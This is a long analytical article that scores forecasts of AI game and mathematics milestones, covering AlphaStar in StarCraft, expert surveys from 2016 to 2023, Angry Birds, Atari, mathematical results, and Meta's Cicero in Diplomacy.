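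Metaculus users predicted a date that was a little too late. On *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, the median forecast was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of the probability ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, five days before that range began. An error of about six months is small for a forecast made in 2016 but large for one made in late 2018.

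Programs' results gave little warning. In November 2017, Kim and Lee reported in *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft—for Now* that a human player had beaten several programs 4–0. By September 2018, the Chinese company Tencent had programs that could beat the game's built-in opponent even when it cheated. But *TStarBots* (2018) cites forum estimates that this opponent played only about as well as a human in the top 30% to 50%. On 3 November 2018, Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project, was asked whether his program could take on players that day and said it was "still a bit early in the research".

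Anyone extrapolating from the progress of StarCraft programs would probably have predicted the milestone too late. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that the programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. The better forecasts probably relied on AlphaGo's example and on DeepMind's announcement in November 2016 that it was working on StarCraft II.

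### How AlphaStar learned

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar's neural network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The network learned to predict each action from what the player could see. They also gave it a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, so that it learned many styles of play instead of one average style. After this stage, AlphaStar was already better than 84% of ranked players.

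Next, AlphaStar played against other versions of itself and adjusted its network to win more often. Training still penalized it for straying too far from human play and, in some games, rewarded it for following a human opening. Without this guidance, it would probably not have discovered certain strategies. For example, a program that fights well with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, because it must build them and learn to use them before they help. In a simplified test, a version trained without human data reached a rating of 149, while the version with all the human data reached 1,540. On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the built-in "Elite" opponent scores 603. AlphaGo's successor, by contrast, had learned Go from self-play alone.

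Ordinary self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. As DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains, a program that favours rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, and eventually return to rock. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league that kept frozen copies of earlier versions as opponents.

The main agents, the versions meant to play humans, spent most of their practice against the opponents that troubled them most. The chance of facing an opponent depends on a weight such as

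(1 − win rate)².

Suppose a main agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

Other members of the league, called exploiters, only had to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. DeepMind periodically reset both kinds to an earlier state so they would look for new weaknesses. In the simplified test, adding exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

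### The matches and the ladder

AlphaStar first beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, though Wünsch was playing Protoss, not his usual race. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist, by the same score. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined whether AlphaStar had won through better decisions or faster actions.

In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to his 270, and its fastest five seconds were also slower than his. But Komincz peaked early in the game, while switching rapidly between his workers and his main building to little effect, whereas AlphaStar peaked in battle, where every action mattered. Korzekwa compared the games with 15 recordings of professional matches and could not confidently find anyone exceeding 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar reached almost 500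 or more in every game it won against Komincz. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics did.

AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. On 24 January 2019, Komincz played a version that had to use a camera, and he won by exploiting its poor handling of its units. That version had trained for half as long as the ones that beat him, so the camera may not explain the whole difference.

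DeepMind then tested AlphaStar on the European ladder, the game's online ranking system, under conditions that Wünsch approved. The program viewed the game through a camera and played all three races anonymously, and the ladder assigned its maps and opponents. It could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute, though the game's own counter could count each one as up to three actions. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players with every race.

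The final version played only 30 games with each race, and most opponents faced it once, without knowing what it was. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not test how well it would perform against players who faced it repeatedly. Huang and colleagues report that it rarely scouted effectively and lost easily to some uncommon strategies, such as the "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive buildings. Byun had identified a real weakness, though he was wrong about how long professionals would stay ahead.

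AlphaStar also played visitors at BlizzCon, a convention run by the game's publisher, on 1 and 2 November 2019. Digital Trends reports that it had the same camera and speed limits there. One opponent was Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion. AlphaStar reportedly won about two-thirds of their games, but Serral played under heavy restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about how a proper match would have gone.

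### Which milestone was it?

In the 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a median forecast of 2021 for StarCraft. According to AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, the milestone required AI to win at least half its games against "the best human Starcraft 2 players" while receiving only video of the screen. "The best" could mean professionals in general or the few at the very top. AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties from the game instead of video.

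The table interprets Churchill's forecast in several ways, using the midpoint of 7.5 years from mid-2017. He was asked about beating "a professional StarCraft player like Byun or Lee", so it is again unclear how good the opponent has to be.

| What counts | Reached? | Wait ratio for Churchill |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a professional, with the machine's advantages | Yes, December 2018 | 5.0 |
| Top 0.2% of ranked players, with a camera and speed limit | Yes, 2019 | About 3.3 |
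| Winning at least half of a series against a leading professional | Arguably, 2023 | About 1.2 |
| Winning at least half of a fair series against the very best player | No | Below 0.8 |
| The same, using only video of the screen | No | Below 0.8 |

Experts disagreed about AlphaStar for the same reason. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be essentially superhuman so soon, "maybe not for another couple of years". Churchill thought AlphaStar was not even close to a world champion's level.

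Speed complicates every row. The survey's wording sets no speed limit, so one could argue that DeepMind would have met the milestone by removing AlphaStar's limit. But in DeepMind's tests, raising the limit made the program slightly weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster version may have spent its training perfecting fast unit control instead of learning a wider range of strategies. A faster AlphaStar might still have beaten Serral, but these tests are a reason to doubt it.

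The video requirement looks less important. Korzekwa talked to machine learning specialists and had the impression that learning from video was within reach. A lab could train a second network to turn the screen into AlphaStar's list of units. But nobody appears to have beaten the best players this way, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* marks the milestone as not achieved.

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat amateurs in June 2018 and a team of former professionals in August, according to Packt Hub. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions. It also beat 99.4% of its online opponents. But according to Vinyals and colleagues, it played with simplified rules and a restricted set of characters, relied on hand-written code for some tasks and did not use a camera. DeepMind's program played the full game of StarCraft, though it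 did not beat the best player. The 2016 survey did not include a question about Dota 2, so it provides no forecast to score.

### After 2019

After the ladder result, David Silver of DeepMind indicated that the laboratory might stop there. Two weeks later, a Metaculus user, SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019), posted a question with a stricter milestone, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* The question closed on 30 November 2023, and its resolution was that no AI had done so by then.

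In 2023 Huang and colleagues, at Tencent, reported the most serious attempt since AlphaStar. Their program, ROA-Star, learned to infer the opponent's strategy from what it could see, and received a reward for scouting that improved its guesses. It trained with far less hardware than AlphaStar. It beat herO, the second-ranked Protoss player, 3–2, and scored 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10 against three others. The total was

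35 wins in 65 games, or 54%.

If the players were equal, luck alone would move that total by about four wins in either direction, so 35 wins is compatible with a program no better than its opponents. The evaluation covered only Protoss-against-Protoss games. The second-ranked Protoss player may well have been among the top ten players overall, and if so, a loose reading of the Metaculus question might have allowed a different answer.

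*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still lists AlphaStar as StarCraft's milestone. *JEV-Star* (September 2026) described a program that used the language model GPT-6 for planning and won all four of its completed games against built-in opponents that did not cheat. Tencent's programs had beaten stronger opponents in 2018, so this was progress for language models but not toward the StarCraft milestone.

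A clearer success came in Generals.io, a much simpler online strategy game that also hides most of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 189–67 record against the player the community considers the best ever. That player had hundreds of games in which to look for weaknesses, an opportunity AlphaStar's ladder opponents lacked. A similar result in StarCraft would settle most of the dispute.

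For his 2019 article, Korzekwa asked 20 people, mostly friends and colleagues, when a program would be clearly better than the best humans at StarCraft while using only the screen and acting at human speed. Their median answer in early 2019 was two years. Nearly eight years later it still hadn't happened, so the wait ratio is below 0.26. The respondents may have been too optimistic about the technology, or they may have assumed that DeepMind would keep going.

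### "Feasible" and "has happened"

The researcher surveys tried to avoid this problem by asking when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. That is a better question about technology, but it is harder to score because the outcome is unknown if nobody tries the task.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a task will be feasible by a certain date, and thinks there is one chance in three that a capable laboratory will then attempt it and succeed by that date. The chance that it happens is

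0.9 × 1/3 = 30%.

If nobody attempts the task, treating the 90% as a forecast that it would happen gives a Brier score of 0.81, while the 30% forecast scores 0.09, even though both forecasts reflect the same view of the technology. But a forecaster could excuse any failed forecast by saying that nobody tried, so a scorer needs separate evidence that the task was within reach. ROA-Star's results on modest hardware are some evidence of this for StarCraft.

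Angry Birds, in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, is a clearer case. The survey asked when AI would play new levels better than the best humans, and the median forecast was 2020. According to *Using Restart Heuristics to Improve Agent Performance in Angry Birds* (2019), researchers had held a yearly contest since 2012 in which programs received only screenshots of the levels, typically eight new ones per round.

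In 2017 the four best programs also played against 45 people (*The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition*, 2018). The forecast on Metaculus' *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) gave AI a 60% chance of winning, but the humans won, so its Brier score was 0.36. In July 2019 the organisers, Renz, Ge and colleagues, asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* (2019) whether this would be the year that AI surpassed people. According to *Atari early*, the milestone had not been reached when the survey's four years were up, even though the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better.

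Angry Birds looks well suited to learning by trial and error, since the controls are simple and each shot has a clear result. No leading laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt, so lack of interest is a plausible explanation for the missed date. But university teams had worked on the game for years without success, and a program had to handle unfamiliar levels in limited time. The missed date is therefore weak evidence that the researchers misjudged the technology.

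### Forecasting from Atari scores

Laboratories kept working on Atari games, which gave forecasters a steady supply of data. Researchers ran the same program on several dozen games, expressed each score as a percentage of a professional game tester's, and reported the median. In early 2016 Brundage plotted the best results to date and extended them with a straight line and an exponential curve. In May he predicted the median would be around 190% to 250% by the end of the year.

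Two DeepMind papers later that year reported scores near the bottom and top of his range. He was forecasting the best result, so only the higher score counted, and he was only just right. He had also drawn the range by eye and looked only seven months ahead. AI Impacts notes that the human testers had only two hours to practise each game and were probably not top players, so even a score of 250% did not mean beating the best humans.

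Brundage published this review in the same post as his 50% forecast for StarCraft. For Atari, he could estimate a rate of improvement from a series of comparable scores. He had no such series for StarCraft programs against professionals, because the programs mostly played one another or the built-in opponent, and he said he was not very confident in the forecast.

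## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023, scored at the end of 2026

Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers answered three large surveys about when machines would be able to do specific tasks, including several games. Their 2016 forecast for poker was almost exactly right. Their forecasts for StarCraft and Angry Birds were too early, at least if we count only what programs have actually done. They were furthest off on mathematics, where AI did in about ten years what they had expected to take 35 to 50.

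### What the 2016 survey asked

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues ran the first survey in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences and that 352 (21%) replied. One part of the survey covered 32 narrow tasks. Each researcher received a few of these at random, so 24 to 52 people considered each task.

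Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers of both groups.

| Task | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Other group: chance within 10 years |
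|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2 | 5 | 10 | 70% |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2 | 4 | 6 | 90% |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 10% |
| Play a random computer game at novice level after ten minutes | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25% |
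| Explain a machine's moves in any game it plays well | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30% |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators | 3 | 6 | 10 | 40% |

Telephone banking is not a game, but it is in the table because the work consists mostly of talking.

The two groups often disagree about the ten-year mark, though their forecasts should roughly match. The first group gave telephone banking a 90% chance within ten years, and the second gave it 40%. For Go, the first group expected an even chance within 8.5 years, while the second gave it only a 10% chance within ten years. Some of the disagreement is noise from small samples. Only 24 people considered the StarCraft task, for example, so each of its medians probably comes from about a dozen answers. But AI Impacts found that the second group's forecasts were later for most of the tasks.

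Grace and her colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they combined them. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. This barely changes the median for poker, which becomes 3.6 years, but raises the median for Go from 8.5 years to 17.6. The experts' forecast for Go could therefore be about 2025 or about 2034, depending on which median is used.

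### The first scoring, in 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the first group's dates in February of that year, about six and a half years after the survey. Since "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year to do the task, he used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey and gave the laboratories one more year to show a result. The researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be met, and he judged that the laboratories had met ten, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15.

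A Brier score requires a probability for each task at 5.5 years, but Levermore had only the dates for 10%, 50% and 90%. He therefore used the highest probability whose date had arrived. This was 90% for poker (whose 90% date fell at exactly 5.5 years), 50% for StarCraft and 10% for the random game. He also used 10% for tasks whose 10% date had not yet arrived.

This gives one forecast of 90%, which came true, seven of 50%, and 24 of 10%, of which six came true. The score is

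(1 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21.

Levermore then tested whether other dates would have scored better. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, so the researchers had the overall pace about right. When he shuffled the dates randomly among the tasks, the score was 0.31, which suggests that the researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

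That second result is weaker than it looks, because he shuffled the dates only once. On a task picked at random from the 32, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.26, one of 50% scores 0.25, and one of 90% has an expected score of 0.56. The average over all possible shuffles is therefore

(24 × 0.26 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.56) / 32 = 0.27.

Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.21, the same as the researchers. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known that share in advance. Still, the equal scores give little evidence that the researchers could tell which tasks would come early and which late.

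The score also depends heavily on six tasks that AI achieved but whose forecasts Levermore had counted as 10%, which contribute more than two-thirds of the total error. For one of these, writing simple Python code, the researchers had given a 10% chance of success within three years and 50% within ten, so a smooth curve would put the chance at 5.5 years closer to 25%. Levermore acknowledges that rounding down penalises the forecasts unfairly.

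Another weakness is that the score depends on someone's judgment of which tasks have been done. Levermore accepted that machines could explain their moves, and rejecting that would improve the score to 0.19. He did not accept that a program had beaten professional testers at all Atari games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human benchmark on the 57 games in the standard test set, and counting that as sufficient would worsen the score to 0.24. The disputes over StarCraft and Angry Birds don't affect the score, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the task is judged done.

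Overall, Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly than they expected in games and robotics.

### The 2022 repeat

AI Impacts ran the survey again between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, a rate of 17%, from researchers who had published at the same two conferences. Another team had surveyed researchers in 2019 and published the results as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but it reworded so many questions that AI Impacts considers much of the data not directly comparable.

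By then Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player poker. Scott Alexander reports in Asterisk that all three judges of the list agreed that this met the poker milestone in 2019. Grace kept the question anyway, to match the earlier survey. A few respondents answered zero years, but the median answer was 2027, eight years after the date the judges agreed on. The respondents also gave 2025 for two tasks that the judges thought machines had managed in 2021.

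A question about something that has already happened might confuse people, so Alexander also looked at five tasks that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those tasks ranged from four to ten years, so these forecasts were also too late.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years rather than a date. Someone who wants to convey that a problem is hard but not hopeless might say "about six years" whether asked in 2016 or in 2022. If the event comes in 2023, the 2016 answer looks much better than the 2022 answer, although both came from the same habit.

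Comparing the two surveys can test whether forecasters keep predicting the same date or the same number of years ahead. If they keep to the same number of years, the predicted date should be six years later in the second survey.

| Task | Years away in 2016 | Years away in 2022 | Slip in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 3 | 5 | 8 years later |
| StarCraft | 5 | 3 | 4 years later |
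| Angry Birds | 4 | 2 | 4 years later |
| Go from few games | 8.5 | 10 | 7.5 years later |
| Random game | 10 | 10 | 6 years later |
| Explaining moves | 10 | 9 | 5 years later |
| Telephone banking | 6 | 5 | 5 years later |
| Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 5 | 24 years earlier |
| Publishable theorems | 50 | 15 | 29 years earlier |

Alexander found a median slip of three years across all 32 tasks, which is halfway between the two patterns. The median for the first seven tasks in this table is five years, so they fit his explanation better than the full list does.

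But a forecaster can reasonably give the same number of years in two surveys. Suppose she thinks the breakthrough a task needs has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year, which makes it about an even bet within five years. If six years pass without it and she has learned nothing else, she should say five years again. No program had met the StarCraft or Angry Birds milestones by 2022, so it was reasonable for respondents to move the dates back, and they moved them by less than six years.

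Poker is better evidence for the habit, because the forecast wait grew from three years to five when the news since 2016 should have cut it to zero. Other explanations are possible, though. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, and many of the new ones may never have heard of Pluribus. Others may have thought that a program had to enter the tournament and win it, in which case a forecast of 2027 was not a mistake about the past. Habit also cannot explain the mathematics answers, because the forecast wait for the Putnam competition fell from 35 years to five.

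If Alexander is right, some of the 2016 survey's accuracy was luck. The poker forecast probably wasn't only luck, though, because researchers gave poker the shortest median wait of any task on the list, and it was one of the first that AI achieved.

### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) widened the pool to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. Each task had around 250 estimates, several times as many as in 2016.

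Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks had moved one year earlier on average. If respondents had simply repeated the previous year's estimates of how many years away each task was, the dates would have moved one year later. So at least some researchers had revised their views in response to the year's events.

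The researchers surveyed in 2023 hardly revised their views on games. They expected only six tasks to take more than ten years, and none of those was a game, so their forecasts for all the game tasks fell before the end of 2033. These tasks still included poker, four years after Pluribus beat professional players. Grace and colleagues tested the changes since 2022 and found none that was statistically significant for any game task. The forecast for poker had come about one year closer, with a confidence interval from 1.4 years further away to 3.5 years closer, and the forecasts for StarCraft and Angry Birds had changed by less than half a year.

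The significant changes were mostly in tasks that involve language. The forecast for writing a best-selling novel moved about six years closer, and the one for giving good answers to questions without definite answers moved five. Telephone banking moved by only a little over a year, which could be chance. The difference between language tasks and games makes sense, because researchers had learned something new about language from ChatGPT, but it was weak evidence about StarCraft or Angry Birds. They also still forecast poker as a future milestone, which is harder to defend.

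### The game tasks in December 2026

The second group's forecasts can now be scored without rounding, because those respondents gave a probability for exactly ten years after the 2016 survey. Under the definition of "feasible", laboratories have until mid-2027 to produce a result, so anything they have done by December 2026 counts.

By July 2019, Pluribus had met the poker criterion, which was to play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". This criterion sets a standard of play and does not require an actual win, which takes luck even for the best players in such a large tournament. Pluribus's opponents included a former World Series champion, though it did not play them under tournament conditions, and nobody has entered a program in the event.

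The criterion for the explanation task is also lenient, because the explanation has to feel "concise and complete to a layman" but doesn't have to give the real reason for the move. Alexander dates the task's completion to 2022, which is reasonable because a language model can describe what a chess engine's move threatens without access to the engine's calculations.

StarCraft is still open for the reasons already given, and no program appears to have beaten the best human players on new Angry Birds levels. Both tasks have now passed even their 90% dates. For Go, the survey estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo about a hundred million. A program would have to beat the best players after learning from roughly 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo, and nobody seems to have published one that does.

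Telephone banking is hard to judge. Current models can hold a conversation and complete tasks on a customer's behalf, but the criterion also requires the service not to annoy customers more than human operators do. To test that, a bank would have to run a trial with real callers and unusual requests, and publish the results.

### Does ARC-AGI-3 settle the random-game task?

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small, turn-based games that a player must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, and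 Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

These results are relevant to the survey task because both tests require a system to learn an unfamiliar game quickly, and the survey allowed training on other games. Scores were near zero in March, but laboratories raised them within eight months, so playing these games was "feasible" in mid-2026 under the survey's definition.

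However, the survey's milestone was for a randomly selected computer game, "including difficult ones". A random draw would include racing games, shooters and long strategy games, many of which keep running while the player thinks. A model that plays small puzzles well may still be too slow to steer a car in a racing game. The ten-minute limit is another difference, since a novice can learn to steer in that time but would barely have started a long strategy game. ARC-AGI-3 therefore makes it more likely that the milestone was within reach, but doesn't show that a model has met it. A fair test would draw games at random from a shop's catalogue and give a model and some human beginners ten minutes with each.

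| Task | Publicly shown? | Wait ratio | Feasible by mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | Yes, 2019 | 0.97 | Yes |
| StarCraft | No | Below 0.48 | Possibly |
| Angry Birds | No | Below 0.39 | Probably |
| Go from few games | No | Below 0.82 | Unclear |
| Random game | Only for simple games | Below 0.96 | Possibly |
| Explaining moves | Yes, 2022 | About 1.5 | Yes |
| Telephone banking | No | Below 0.58 | Probably |

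If only tasks that somebody has publicly done count, the second group's ten-year forecasts for the six game tasks have a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. If StarCraft, Angry Birds and the random game also count, as feasible but not done, the score improves to 0.21. The first group made bolder forecasts, and under Levermore's rounding method it scores 0.40 on the first count and 0.13 on the second. How accurate the researchers appear therefore depends mostly on what laboratories could have done if they had tried.

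### Mathematics

The 2016 survey also included two mathematics tasks. The first group of researchers gave a median of 35 years, or 2051, for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, and 50 years, or 2066, for it to routinely choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish. The second group gave each task a 5% chance within ten years.

The Putnam forecast was far too late. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (*AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). In September, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). A laboratory with such a model could surely match the best Putnam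 entrants, so the wait ratio is at least 3.4.

The outcome of the theorem task is nearly as clear. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI*, also in October, that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

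People chose OpenAI's problems, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so neither result fully meets the requirement that the machine also come up with the theorems. But meeting that requirement is unlikely to take another forty years. If the proofs alone are enough, the wait ratio is about 4.8.

Researchers from the same pool, surveyed in the same weeks, had a wait ratio of almost exactly 1 on poker. In the second group, the 70% forecast for poker scores 0.09, while the 5% forecasts for mathematics score 0.90 each. The survey assigned tasks at random, so it is unlikely that the better forecasters happened to get poker.

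The comparison favours poker in one respect. By 2026, a fifty-year forecast from 2016 can only have been proved wrong by the milestone arriving sooner than predicted, so all the errors visible so far on long forecasts are in that direction. This doesn't make the mathematics errors any smaller, but other long forecasts on the list, such as 30 years for a best-selling novel, may still turn out to be about right.

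The difference may have come from how much evidence the researchers had. By 2016 programs had essentially solved one form of two-player poker and were playing professionals at another. Researchers had no similar results in mathematics from which to judge how far machines were from producing publishable theorems. Hidden information doesn't explain the difference, since only poker involves it.

Later respondents gave better forecasts for the Putnam competition, with a 2022 median of 2027, but their forecasts for research were still much too late. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". Three years later Anthropic reported, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis,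 a central conjecture in computer science. If that counts as such a problem, the wait ratio is about 9.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in 2026.

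## Diplomacy: forecasting a game won by negotiation

Meta's program Cicero placed in the top 10% of players in an online league of full-press Diplomacy in autumn 2022. The two people known to have forecast a date for a similar result had expected it in 2025 and around 2029. But Cicero played short, anonymous games, and later experiments suggest that its success came more from tactics than from negotiation. No program appears to have proved better than the best human players at the full game, so some forecasts for that milestone now look too early.

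### The rules, and why self-play is not enough

Each player runs one of seven European powers, starting in 1901, and tries to control a majority of the supply centres, which are marked territories on the map. Players negotiate in private and may break their promises. Meta AI describes the game as a combination of Risk, poker and the television show Survivor.

Much of the talk is about support. All units are equally strong, so one army can't push another out of a territory unless a second unit supports the attack. The supporting unit may belong to another player. Italy might need an Austrian army's support to take Bulgaria from Turkey, and it finds out whether Austria kept its word only when everyone's orders are revealed.

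Self-play works well in two-player poker, but a Diplomacy program also needs allies, and practising against itself can teach it conventions that no human ally shares. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. A program that practises only with copies of itself might settle on the left and never crash in training, then collide with other drivers in a country that drives on the right. More practice with copies would not help, because both conventions work equally well among copies.

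Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper that introduced Cicero, that one of their self-play programs was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy without talk but did poorly in games with several humans, because its play didn't fit what potential allies expected. Language makes the problem worse, since programs that learn to negotiate only with each other can develop a code that people can't read. In 2017, bridge players had raised the same worry about bidding.

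### Forecasts before November 2022

Noam Brown, co-creator of Libratus and Pluribus, started working on Diplomacy in 2019. He recalled in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a news story from the week after Meta announced Cicero, that he had at first expected success to take a decade. He said an AI that could talk strategy and build trust had "seemed like science fiction".

AI quickly became strong at the version of Diplomacy without talk. In 2020 a program called SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of players on the website webDiplomacy, according to *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a forum post from the day of Meta's announcement. That June, after an earlier and weaker result from DeepMind, the writer known as Gwern wrote that agents using natural language "surely can't be too much more difficult". Gwern later quoted this remark in *Meta AI announces Cicero*,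 a discussion on the forum LessWrong, as evidence of having foreseen the result. The remark was right about the direction of progress but didn't give a date.

Yoram Bachrach, who worked on Diplomacy at DeepMind, was more cautious in February 2021. He said that games with negotiation required progress in understanding other players' minds and in communicating goals and plans, and that "these are early days". He didn't give a date either.

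In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told a story of the next five years in which AIs play Diplomacy "as well as human experts" in 2025. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he explains that he wrote the story by making his best guess about one year and then continuing from there, and that he was never confident every event in it would happen. The 2025 date is still close to a median forecast, since he was trying to describe the most likely course of events.

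Another estimate came after the announcement, when an online commenter thought they might have given a 30 to 45% chance of success at full-press Diplomacy if asked a few weeks earlier. The commenter named no deadline. If the estimate was for success by the end of 2022, its Brier score is between 0.30 and 0.49, worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. People who already know an outcome tend to remember having thought it likelier than they did, so the commenter's estimate before the announcement may have been lower.

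SearchBot's ranking showed that tactics were no longer an obstacle, but none of these forecasters had a series of scores from which to estimate how fast programs were learning to negotiate. Gwern noted that earlier negotiating programs were so weak that Meta had no meaningful baseline to compare Cicero with.

### How Cicero chose its moves

Cicero had a planner, which worked out what everyone was likely to do, and a dialogue model, which wrote messages. Bakhtin and colleagues trained both on games from webDiplomacy. Their dataset contained 125,261 games, 40,408 of which included conversations, totaling 12.9 million messages.

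The planner started from a model that imitated people. Given the board and the conversation so far, this model estimated how likely a human in each position was to give each possible set of orders. Imitation alone was unreliable, partly because the model could learn false connections between what people say and what they do. Cicero therefore corrected the estimates with a procedure called piKL, which assumes that each player wants a good result but won't stray too far from normal human play. In symbols, each player maximises

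expected value − *λ* × (distance from the imitation model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number *λ* sets how strongly the human model holds the prediction in place. The solution gives each action *a* a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / *λ*),

where *τ*(*a*) is the imitation model's probability for the action and *Q*(*a*) is its expected value.

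Suppose the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of retreating and a 20% chance of attacking. Retreating is worth 0.5 to England and attacking is worth 0.6. The odds of an attack are then

(0.2 / 0.8) × exp(0.1 / *λ*).

If *λ* is 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%, hardly more than the imitation model's figure. If *λ* is 0.1, the chance is 40%. If *λ* is 0.01, it is more than 99.9%, because the prediction then depends almost entirely on England's interests rather than on human habit.

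The value of England's attack depends on what France and Germany do, and the value of their moves depends on what England does. piKL therefore repeats the calculation many times and averages the results, much as regret matching does in poker. Its predictions approach an equilibrium of the modified game, in which every player is penalized for playing unlike a human.

Cicero chose its own orders as the best reply to these predictions, using a much smaller *λ* of 0.003. If people would choose one action a tenth as often as another, that lowered its score by only 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007, on the planner's value scale. So Cicero predicted that others would play like people, but its own play could readily depart from human habits.

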